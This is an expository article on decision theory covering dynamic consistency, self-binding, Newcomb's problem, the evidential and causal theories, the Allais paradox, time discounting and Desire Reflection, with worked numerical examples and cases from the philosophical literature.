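# Dynamic consistency, self-recommendation and reflective consistency in decision theory

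## Decision theories, plans and choices made over time

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she cannot be sure what her options will lead to. "A decision theory" can also mean a particular rule that takes the agent's beliefs, values and available options and returns the options she may rationally choose. Much of the subject concerns single choices, but a smaller literature covers how such a rule fares over a sequence of choices and what happens when the agent applies it to her own way of choosing.

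An agent who follows such a rule is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still favours the plan she ranked best at the start. She has a demand for binding if she would pay now to restrict her later choices. Her rule is self-recommending if it counts itself among the permissible picks when she uses it to choose among decision theories. She is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to rewrite the process that produces her decisions or to build a successor to act for her, she would approve keeping the kind of process she has. All four ideas concern, loosely, whether the agent stands by her own way of choosing, but she can do so in one sense and not in another. Finding out where they differ takes a few standard tools.

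### Credence, utility and expected utility

An agent's credences are her degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. Her utilities are numbers that measure how much she values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, adapt an example from the philosopher James Joyce that shows why the words "if she performs the act" matter. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist threatens to smash the windshield unless she pays him $10. A new windshield costs $1,000. She is 90% confident that he will keep his word whether or not she pays. Paying costs her $10 and leaves a 10% chance of losing $1,000, so its expected value is −$110. Refusing leaves a 90% chance of losing $1,000, so its expected value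 is −$900, and she should pay. If she used the same probability of a broken windshield for both acts, refusing would come out $10 ahead, which is absurd.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the general formula with a gap in it:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over all possibilities w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) stands for the probability of w if the agent does a. Two rival theories define cr(w : a) differently.

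Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the agent's credence in w conditional on a, written cr(w | a). It ranks acts by the outcomes she should expect on learning that she performs them. Causal decision theory (CDT), in the version Spencer and Wells adopt, uses her credence that w would result if she were to do a. That conditional holds fixed whatever the act does not influence, so CDT ranks acts by the outcomes she can expect them to cause. Under both theories, the moviegoer should pay, because payment is a cause of an intact windshield and is evidence of one for that reason. The theories' rankings can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not help cause.

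### Plans and trees

A table can represent a single choice, with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. For a series of choices, we need a tree. Each choice node is a point where the agent must act, each branch from it is an available act, and each complete path ends in an outcome. In Meacham's formal definition, every node has its own decision problem, consisting of the agent's credences, utilities and options at that point, so her beliefs and values can both change between nodes. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node she might reach.

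The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces such trees with Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens on his way home to Ithaca. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail free and choose again once he hears the song. The utilities in this sketch are illustrative, and they record how he values the outcomes before the voyage:

```
start --- tie to the mast ----------------> home, some humiliation (8)
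      \
       -- sail free --- continue home ----> home, no humiliation (10)
                    \
                     -- stay -------------> life on the island (0)
```

Ulysses knows that the song will change what he wants. At the second node he will prefer staying to going home.

A naive chooser ignores this. Of the three paths, he chooses to sail free and continue home, which is worth 10, and sets off. At the island he follows his new preference and stays, which is worth 0 by his original standards.

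A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He predicts that he would stay if he reached the island unbound, so he rules out the path worth 10 and chooses the mast, worth 8, over staying, worth 0. The method also works if he is unsure what he would do. If he gave probability q to continuing home, sailing free would be worth 10q, and he would risk it only if q exceeded 0.8. Having himself tied up is an act of binding, which irrevocably fixes his later choice.

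A resolute chooser adopts the plan worth 10 and carries it out regardless of the song. He does best on these numbers, but it is unclear whether such an agent is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry doubts that choosing against one's all-things-considered preference makes sense. If Ulysses cares about keeping to his plans, that concern belongs in his utilities at the second node, and he is then doing what he prefers. If he is unable to depart from the plan, he has no real choice at the second node. Defenders of resolute choice such as Edward McClennen also typically have in mind a different kind of agent from Ulysses, whose values change when he hears the song. Their agent has stable values but violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says roughly that a consequence two options share should not affect the preference between them. The entry favors sophisticated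 choice.

People who agree that Ulysses should be tied up still disagree about whether he is perfectly rational. Some say he is, since he picks the best option open to him. Others say he is rational at the first node but falls short over the whole period, because he follows a sequence he considers worse than another in the tree. They disagree because the first group is assessing a single act and the second a course of action.

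### Newcomb's problem

The most famous problem in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices was published by Robert Nozick in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this. Nozick specified only that the prediction is almost certainly correct; *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) is among the works that give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. Here, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

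| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT conditions on the act. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so her credence that the box is full is 0.99. If she takes both, it is 0.01. The evidential values are therefore:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

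EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these prizes, and a predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

CDT treats the contents of the box as settled, since the agent's choice cannot alter what the predictor did yesterday. It therefore uses the same credence p that the box is full to evaluate both options. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

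Neither calculation will move someone who rejects the formula behind it, and Spencer and Wells accordingly set out the usual case for two boxes without any expected values. It starts from a thought that is easy to feel the pull of: if the million is there, both boxes together hold more than one, and if it is not, both boxes together still hold more than one. Stated that loosely, the reasoning proves too much. The moviegoer could argue in the same way that she is $10 better off refusing to pay whether her windshield ends up broken or intact. Her mistake is that the state of the windshield depends on what she does. The repaired argument covers only states that the agent knows she cannot causally influence. One option causally dominates another if it has the better outcome in every one of a full set of such states, and the argument then runs:

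1. It is never rationally permissible to choose a causally dominated option.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one.
3. So the agent is rationally required to take both boxes.

The second premise follows from the set-up, so a one-boxer has to deny the first. She will say that her choice can give her excellent evidence about a state she cannot influence, and that she would be foolish to ignore that evidence. This remains the main disagreement between the two theories. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for example, treats the evidential and causal arguments as central to what defines the problem.

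Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, also think the first premise is false. In one of their cases, a reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent offers her box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor expects her to take one box, the other holds all the money; if the predictor expects her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The causal expected values of the boxes therefore always total $100, so at least one box has a value of $50 or more, and CDT never permits taking the envelope. Yet an agent who reaches for either box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells judge that she must take the envelope, and they use the case to build a counterexample to causal dominance. They can reject the standard argument for two-boxing and still accept its conclusion because their own argument rests on a different principle, which links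 rational choice to guidance and to the actual value of the options.

### Acts, plans, theories and procedures

"Is one-boxing better?" can be a question about at least four different objects, and the verdicts need not match.

The dispute so far has been about acts. An act is what the agent does at one node, and it is assessed by the credences, utilities and options she has there. Meacham describes CDT and EDT as accounts of "what acts one ought to perform", not of how to reason when deciding.

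A plan covers a whole decision tree, and an agent's ranking of it depends on where in the tree the agent is. Before the voyage, Ulysses ranks "sail free and continue home" first, but once he hears the Sirens' song, he ranks the same plan below staying. To test for dynamic consistency, one compares such rankings from different points along the same path.

A decision theory is more general than a plan for a particular tree, since it gives verdicts for every problem the agent could face. To compare theories, Meacham uses comprehensive strategies, functions that assign an act to every possible decision problem. One can identify the strategies that describe a follower of a given theory, then evaluate them relative to some credences and utilities. Scoring theories this way can produce familiar figures for Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives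 $990,000 and $11,000 as the sums that followers of EDT and CDT, respectively, can expect to receive if the predictor is 99% likely to foresee what each will do. A causal decision theorist can accept both sums and deny only that $990,000 measures the value of taking one box once the boxes are in front of her.

Finally, a decision procedure is the process actually running in the agent. Two procedures can yield the same choices, one by long calculation and the other by habit, and which one the agent has may still affect the outcome. In another case from Spencer and Wells, a firefighter has worked out the causal expected value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but has lost the notecard with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which of them scored 10. Everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate.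 The right-hand door in fact scored 10, so CDT ranks it first. Having a procedure that required her to recompute the ranking would be disastrous, and Spencer and Wells conclude that she ought to use the middle door.

Procedures can also matter because of how other people react to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a story of Derek Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and since threats no longer affect him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is sensible, even though what the man says and does under its influence is not.

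Causal decision theorists can describe Newcomb's problem similarly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they may grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, an agent who arrives without the disposition has prepared badly, but it is too late to change that, so she should take both boxes.

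In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor's model of her mirrors the same function, so when she supposes that its output is "one box", she also supposes that the opaque box is very probably full. The expected value of taking one box is $990,000 and that of taking both is $11,000, so she takes one. She asks what would follow if her existing procedure reached a different conclusion, not whether to have a different procedure. The theory therefore falls somewhere between assessing an act and assessing whether to have a procedure.

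McClennen and David Gauthier tie the two assessments together. They hold that a rational person acts on the deliberative procedure that best serves her concerns, even when some other act would serve them better at the moment of choice. They test this view on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm, and the money arrives before the time for drinking, whether or not the person then drinks. Someone who always picks the best available act will see no reason to drink in the afternoon, will foresee this at midnight, and so will struggle to form the intention. Someone who reliably sticks to worthwhile plans can form the intention and collect the money. Gauthier and McClennen infer that a person who did well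 to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Critics who find that conclusion absurd can agree that it is advantageous to be such a person while rejecting the inference from the merit of having the procedure to the merit of the act it produces.

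## Dynamic consistency: doing later what looked best earlier

Someone lacks dynamic consistency if she ranks a plan first and later no longer does, even though nothing has surprised her in between. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, she may think at midnight that the best plan is to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, but by the afternoon prefer to pour it away.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, raised the question for a more ordinary case. A consumer plans how to use up a fixed stock over some period. He chooses the plan that is best by his present standards, but he can reconsider at any later date. Strotz asked whether the consumer will follow the plan even if his expectations about his future desires and means prove correct, and concluded that in general he will not.

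### Keeping a plan and still ranking it first

An agent is dynamically consistent in the preference sense if the plan she ranks best at the outset remains the one she ranks best at each later point it leads to. She is dynamically consistent in the weaker, behavioural sense if she carries out whatever plan she adopts.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond published an example that separates the two. Lotito presents it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* as a tree with the same shape as Ulysses' voyage. A man is considering an addictive drug. His first preference is to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, his second is to abstain, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, though, he will prefer continuing to stopping.

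If he is naive, he plans to stop in time, starts, and becomes an addict, so he fails in both senses. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and abstains. He keeps to that plan, which satisfies the behavioural sense. But he still fails in the preference sense, because he ranks stopping in time first at the outset and knows that he would rank it below addiction if he reached the point of having to stop.

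Writers use the term "dynamic consistency" differently. Lotito credits the sophisticated chooser with avoiding dynamic inconsistency, because his later choices match his plan. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, tells the same story about alcohol and concludes that the sophisticated chooser violates dynamic consistency, because the plan he keeps is not the one he thinks best. She calls what he achieves "behavioural consistency". Lotito and Etchart-Vincent agree about what he does and prefers. Lotito also finds a still weaker notion in Hammond's papers of 1982, on which a choice is consistent if it continues some plan that the agent's earlier choices have left open. Every choice does that, so even the naive addict's choices count as consistent.

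The preference sense is hard to test because an agent may not act on the plan she ranks best. Etchart-Vincent's test compares her choices in the tree with her choices in a second problem, which has the same events but requires her to fix all her choices before any uncertainty resolves. She is dynamically consistent if she chooses the same way in both. The sophisticated addict fails this test because he abstains in the tree but would fix "take it, then stop" if he could. A resolute chooser passes it. But if she carries out the original plan while preferring, at that moment, to do something else, she still fails in the preference sense as defined here, because her rankings have changed.

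### When choosing well at each point gives the best plan

An agent who maximizes expected utility faces none of these conflicts if the state of the world does not depend on her choices, her utilities stay fixed, and she updates by conditionalization. When she learns E, her new credence in each state is then her old credence in that state given E. Siniscalchi (2011) describes it as a standard result that Bayesian updating, together with unchanging attitudes to risk, ensures dynamic consistency.

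The proof is short. Suppose the agent will learn which of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ is true and will then act. A plan f assigns an act f(Eᵢ) to each piece of news. The expected utility of the plan is the sum, over all states s, of cr(s) times the utility of what the plan yields in s. If s is one of the states in which she learns Eᵢ, then cr(s) = cr(Eᵢ) · cr(s | Eᵢ), so grouping the states by the news they bring gives

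EU(f) = Σᵢ cr(Eᵢ) · [ Σₛ cr(s | Eᵢ) · u(f(Eᵢ), s) ]

The bracketed expression is the expected utility she will assign to the act f(Eᵢ) once she learns Eᵢ. The plan's value is therefore the average of its values after each piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. The weights are the same for every plan, and changing the act planned for one piece of news changes only one bracket. So she maximizes the total by maximizing each bracket, which she also does by waiting for the news and then picking the best act.

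A grower, for instance, will hear a forecast and then plant rice or wheat. She gives a wet forecast credence 0.4 and a dry one 0.6. After a wet forecast, rice has an expected utility of 10 and wheat 6; after a dry one, rice has 2 and wheat 8. The plan of planting rice if wet and wheat if dry is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. Always planting wheat is worth 7.2, always planting rice 5.2, and going against the forecast 3.6. The best plan is the one she will want to follow whichever forecast she hears. The same argument applies to longer decision trees if one starts with the last choices, finds their best values, and uses those as the payoffs of the choices before them.

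Besides conditionalization, the proof requires that the weights cr(Eᵢ) be the same whatever she plans, and that what happens after one piece of news not depend on what she would have done after another. Counterfactual mugging violates the second requirement, because a predictor pays her in one situation according to what she would do in a different one.

### Rewards that shrink with distance

An agent's utilities can change merely because time passes. Suppose an agent counts a reward at full value if it comes today and at half value if it comes on any later day. She can choose a reward of 6 on day 1 or a reward of 10 on day 2.

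| | 6 on day 1 | 10 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Value on day 1 | 6 | 5 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the 10, but on day 1 she takes the 6. She has learned nothing in between, and the rewards are the same size. Her choice changes because she violates the condition that utilities stay fixed. On day 0 she weights days 1 and 2 equally, but on day 1 she gives day 1 twice the weight of day 2.

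Strotz distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by its date and weighting it by how far away it is. He might give champagne on September 26 a certain weight because it is his birthday, or because the day is so many months away. A weight based on the date stays the same as the day approaches, but a weight based on distance can change. He then proved that an agent who discounts by distance will keep to every plan only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that a delay of t days multiplies a reward's value by kᵗ for some fixed k. He called this the harmony case. With the rewards above, such an agent compares 6k with 10k² on day 0 and 6 with 10k on day 1. The day-0 comparison is the day-1 comparison multiplied by k, so her preference is the same on both days. She prefers to wait if k is above 0.6 and prefers the early reward if k is below 0.6, so even a very impatient agent with k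 = 0.5 is consistent.

Real discounting often seems to lack this form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological research suggests that humans and other animals can switch from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as the earlier reward gets close. The entry gives the example of a person who always means to start saving for retirement but, each time the moment comes, prefers one more small indulgence.

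In a consumption problem like Strotz's, an observer may be able to see little of this. Suppose a consumer has 12 units to spread over three days, with the same weights of 1 for today and ½ for each later day. His utility from a day's consumption is its logarithm. The best division equalizes weighted marginal utility across the days, which with logarithmic utility means dividing the stock in proportion to the weights. On day 0 he plans to consume 6, 3 and 3. On day 1 he has 6 left and weights the remaining days 1 and ½, so he consumes 4 and leaves 2. Strotz called a consumer who does not foresee this change a spendthrift.

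A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences foresees that on day 1 he will split whatever remains two to one. With logarithmic utility, knowing this gives him no reason to change what he consumes on day 0, so he too consumes 6, then 4, then 2. Unlike the naive consumer, he has kept to his plan. But on day 0 he still prefers 6, 3, 3 to the plan he adopts.

Strotz thought rationality required only that a person in this position take the coming conflict into account. The person could settle for the best plan he will actually follow, or he could restrict his later choices in advance, even if the restriction has drawbacks.

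### Risks already borne

Dynamic consistency can also fail when tastes never change, if the agent does not maximize expected utility. The standard example starts from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised:

- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

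Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. The options within each pair share an 89% chance of the same prize ($1 million in the first pair, nothing in the second). Without that shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. Preferring the first option in one pair and the second in the other therefore violates the independence axiom.

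Howard Raiffa turned this into a two-stage problem, which Lotito describes. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. The agent gets a fixed prize if she draws orange. If she draws white, she chooses between A, $1 million for certain, and B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. She states her plan at 8:55, draws at 9:00, and chooses at 9:05. When the orange prize is $1 million, planning A amounts to taking the certain million in the first Allais choice. When it is nothing, planning B amounts to taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. So an agent with the common preferences plans A if orange pays $1 million and B if it pays nothing.

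But at 9:05, with a white ball in her hand, she must choose between A and B in both versions. If she considers only what can still happen, she will make the same choice in both and so abandon her plan in one.

A simple risk-sensitive rule shows which. The expected utility of a gamble equals the utility of its worst outcome plus each further step up in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Let the agent square those probabilities, which makes her give less weight to gains she is unsure of, and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. (This is a case of risk-weighted expected utility, whose verdict on itself is a separate matter.) The values are:

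| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at 8:55, orange pays $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Plan at 8:55, orange pays nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| Choice at 9:05, looking only ahead | 1 | 1.65 |

She has the Allais preferences at 8:55, but at 9:05 she wants B. When the orange balls pay $1 million, her plan to choose A therefore fails. If she preferred the certain million at 9:05, her plan to choose B would fail in the other version instead. A sophisticated agent would predict her later choice and plan on B in both versions, as an expected utility maximizer might. The sophisticated agent keeps her plan, but when the orange balls pay $1 million, she still ranks A above B at the outset.

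Etchart-Vincent presents the general theorem, which goes back to Hammond. It concerns agents who have complete, transitive and continuous preferences and satisfy two further principles. "Consequentialism", as this literature uses the word, means that at any node the agent considers only what can still happen from there. "Reduction" means that she treats a multi-stage gamble as equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Such an agent is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if she satisfies independence. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* explores a similar way to derive independence, using dynamic consistency, separability and a reduction principle, and traces all three to a single consequentialist hypothesis about whole trees and their remaining parts.

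One can read the theorem as an argument for expected utility or as a list of conditions to give up. An agent who violates independence can drop dynamic consistency and settle for sophisticated planning. She can instead drop reduction, though Etchart-Vincent notes that she then loses the ordinary way of calculating probabilities in trees, or she can drop consequentialism.

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) took the last course. As Lotito reports his view, a risk that has passed is gone because the agent has borne it, but it can still matter to what she should now prefer. So at 9:05 she should still evaluate the whole gamble, including the 89% chance of orange that did not come up. If orange would have paid $1 million, she compares 1 with 0.9901 and takes A. If orange would have paid nothing, she compares 0.0121 with 0.02 and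 takes B. In both versions she does what she planned and prefers to do so.

Lotito treats this as substantially the same model as McClennen's resolute choice. Both lead to the same behaviour here, but Machina's version is less open to the objection that a resolute agent acts against her all-things-considered preference. His agent has no contrary preference to resist at 9:05, because her later preferences already take the past risk into account.

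Comparing two people who have each just drawn a white ball shows most easily what she gives up. They have the same tastes and face the same two options with the same probabilities. The only difference between them is what an orange ball would have paid, yet one takes A and the other takes B. The one who takes A turns down a gamble that she would value at 1.65, against 1 for the sure million, if she had faced no earlier risks. She also needs a record of the risks she has already faced, and her choice may depend on how far back it goes.

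A defender can answer that missing out on $5 million and getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had a guaranteed million, and that may well be true. But if the disappointment is what matters, it is part of the outcome and belongs in her utilities. Once she includes it, she may no longer be violating independence. Machina's reply is most distinctive, and hardest to accept, when the two outcomes are equally good and the past risk still changes which option she should prefer.

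### News that depends on the choice

The remaining failure involves an agent with fixed utilities who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must take one of two bets on every game:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
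| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without further information, a bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. EDT and CDT both recommend betting on the Yankees. Over the ten games in Meacham's version, the agent expects to gain $7.

Now suppose she follows EDT, and a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games tells her before each bet whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet pays $2 on them and $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she again bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet costs $1 on them and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over ten games. She can work all this out before the first game. She then thinks the best plan is to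 bet on the Yankees every time, but she knows that she will want to bet on the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears.

The baseline proof fails here because the weights are no longer the same for every plan. If she always bets on the Yankees, she has a 90% chance of hearing that she will win. If she always bets on the Red Sox, she has a 10% chance. The values of the two plans are:

- always the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70
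- always the Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

After either announcement the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, but adopting it as a plan makes the good announcement much less likely. (Plans that change the bet with the announcement would leave the predictor with nothing true to say in some games, and Meacham excludes agents who are disposed to follow them.)

Arntzenius has a related example without a predictor. Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", and notices that the Red Sox bet pays $1 more in each. If he used the same credences in winning and losing for both bets, he would always back the Red Sox. The moviegoer makes the same mistake about her windshield. A follower of EDT normally avoids it because she considers how likely she is to win given each bet. The announcement removes this protection, because once she is certain whether she will win or lose,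 her credence no longer varies with the bet.

CDT appears to be dynamically consistent here, on the assumption, which Arntzenius states in a footnote, that the bettor has no credences about which bet he will place. This bettor gives the Yankees a 90% chance of winning whatever he hears, so he values a bet on them at $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox at −$0.70, and he backs the Yankees throughout. Without the assumption, a bettor who was sure he would back the Yankees and heard that he would lose could infer that the Red Sox were going to win, and CDT would then recommend backing the Red Sox. The predictor's words have no causal influence on the game, as Meacham points out, but they can still be evidence about it.

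### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He makes this precise with a principle modelled on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle for belief, which requires an agent's credence in a proposition to equal the credence she now expects to have in it later. Desire Reflection imposes the same requirement on desirability, the strength of her all-things-considered desire for something:

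Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Here Des₁ and Des₂ are her desirabilities at an earlier and a later time, and E₁ is the average she expects at the earlier time. The principle allows her tastes to change. She may like bananas better today and know she will like oranges better tomorrow. But it does not allow her to prefer today to get a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow she will prefer to get an orange for that lunch.

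Someone who violates the principle may be open to exploitation. If she would pay 10 cents today to change Thursday's order from orange juice to coffee, and knows that tomorrow she would pay 10 cents to change it back, a merchant can collect 20 cents and leave her with her original order. Arntzenius concedes that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, though he still finds her preferences worrying.

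His case against EDT needs only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that come about merely through conditionalizing on evidence. He supports it by analogy with a friend who shares your values and initial credences but has since learned something more. If the friend could not tell you what it was but could advise you, you should take the advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as that friend.

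EDT violates the weak principle in a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $10 if the predictor, who is 90% reliable, expected Mary to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The other box holds $1. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Mary types her choice into a computer. Later, when she is no longer certain what she typed, she sees what is in A. If A holds $10, taking both is worth $11 and taking A alone is worth $10. If A is empty, the values are $1 and $0. She knew from the start that she would come to rate taking both boxes higher, whatever she saw.

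The cause is the same as in the baseball bets. The value EDT gives an act today is the average of the values the act may have after each piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is given the act. Desire Reflection instead weights those values by how likely the news is overall. The two averages can differ whenever the act is evidence about what Mary will learn.

CDT uses an agent's unconditional credences in causal situations, which settle how outcomes depend on her acts. Her expected future credence in each situation equals her present one, so the averages agree and CDT satisfies the weak principle. Arntzenius requires the situations to be fine-grained enough that each one, together with an act, fixes the outcome or at least its chances. The result then covers any news about the world before the act. Arntzenius finds that James Joyce's version of CDT also satisfies the principle, provided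 that learning does not change how the agent revises her credences when she supposes that she performs an act. So does Leonard Savage's theory, which also uses unconditional credences in states. But Savage's theory places no restriction on what counts as a state, so it would let Harry back the Red Sox, which shows that a theory can satisfy the principle and still give bad advice.

*Desire Reflection*, a blog post replying to Arntzenius, applies his argument to a case with no predictor. A lottery ticket costs $1 and gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. She sensibly prefers to buy. Later, having forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. In either case she hopes she did not buy one, since $1,000 is better than $999 if she won, and $0 is better than −$1 if she lost. She violates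 Arntzenius's principle but seems to have done nothing wrong. The post instead recommends a conditional principle, on which she should desire X to degree x now, given that she will later desire X to degree x through rational learning. Mary satisfies this principle because, on the supposition that she will value not buying at $1,000, not buying amounts to winning without a ticket.

The lottery also weakens the analogy with the friend. A friend who followed EDT and already knew the result would advise Mary not to buy a ticket, whatever the result was, and if she took such advice she would almost never win. It is safe to defer to someone better informed when the extra information is about facts that do not depend on one's own actions. In the lottery the facts do depend on what Mary does, and in Newcomb's problem the two sides disagree about whether the evidential connection between act and prediction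 should count. Followers of EDT therefore have good reason to reject Weak Desire Reflection as a general requirement. A causal decision theorist who wants to use it against them has to defend a version restricted to facts the agent cannot influence, which they are unlikely to grant because it already favours causal dependence over evidential dependence.

Dynamic consistency concerns whether an agent still ranks her best plan first when she has to act on it. Desire Reflection instead concerns the average of her future desires for a thing, whether or not she has any choice left to make about it. Mary violates Desire Reflection even though she makes only one choice at the computer and abandons no plan.

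An agent can also satisfy Desire Reflection and yet turn against his plan. Arntzenius uses a case from Andy Egan in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on his pressing and 0 conditional on his not pressing. Under CDT, the value of pressing is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so he decides to press. Once he is sure he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to −89.

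Arntzenius counts this as a violation of his "no regrets" maxim and a real problem for CDT. Yet Johnny satisfies the Desire Reflection equation. His credences imply that he starts out about 1.1% confident that he will press. If he learned that he would press, he would value pressing at −89, and if he learned that he would not, he would value it at 10. Weighted by 1.1% and 98.9%, those values average 8.9, which is the value he assigned to pressing at the start.

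## Wanting to bind one's future self

An agent who foresees that she will abandon her best plan may try to bind herself to it now, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The value of binding herself depends on what she expects to do otherwise. She may expect to do badly because of something about herself, such as a poor memory, or because of the decision theory she follows.

### Extra options and extra willpower

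Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "the ability to bind oneself". It could mean having additional acts to choose from, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. Or it could mean having the same acts as everyone else and enough resolve to carry out any plan one makes.

Meacham makes the idea of extra options exact with the binding closure of a decision tree, which is the tree formed by adding to each node a new act for every comprehensive strategy. The new act has the same outcome, in the respects that matter, as following that strategy from that node onwards would have had. An agent who faces such a tree can bind herself in this sense. Ulysses' binding closure therefore contains an act that takes him home with no humiliation, worth 10. Being tied to the mast is an inferior version of this act, since he loses 2 units of dignity.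 Meacham also allows for partial binding, where the agent settles what she will do in some situations and leaves the rest open.

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) reports Jon Elster's definition of commitment, on which an agent commits herself if she acts now in a way that removes some of the options she would otherwise have had later. Being able to bind herself therefore gives her an additional option now, which leaves her with fewer options later if she takes it.

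Only extra options can make a follower of standard decision theory (EDT or CDT) better off. Suppose she gains perfect willpower and nothing else. If she plans to do what her theory recommends at each node, she does what she would have done anyway. If she plans to do something else, carrying out the plan means choosing an act that her theory forbids, so she is no longer following it. If she instead gains the option to bind herself, she can choose it because it has the highest expected utility now, and she never reaches the node where her theory would have recommended a different act.

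One could blur the distinction by saying that when a person of iron will makes up her mind, she performs an act that leads straight to the plan's outcome. Verbeek criticizes Scott Shapiro's similar proposal that a genuine decision removes the alternatives. In Verbeek's retelling, Ulysses is an office worker who decides to go home to Penelope rather than join his friends at a bar called the Sirens. If the decision made it impossible for him to enter the bar, nobody could decide to go home and then wrongly spend the night drinking. Verbeek thinks the decision leaves Ulysses able to enter the bar but makes it irrational to do so. That may be a good account of what plans do, but it is not an account of binding, because the later choice is still open.

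### What binding is worth

The most an agent would pay to bind herself is a natural measure of her demand for binding. It is the difference between two values, both by her present standards:

price = (value of the best course she could bind herself to) − (value of what she expects if she leaves the choice open)

An agent has a demand for binding if the most she would give up for it is above zero. For example, the present-biased sophisticate who expects to take the early reward would give up as much as 2 units on day 0 to make herself wait. Ulysses expects to stay on the island if he sails free, so perfect binding is worth 10 − 0 = 10 to him, and he gains by giving up 2 to be tied to the mast. If he gave himself a 70% chance of resisting the song, sailing free would be worth 7 and he would give up at most 3 to be bound.

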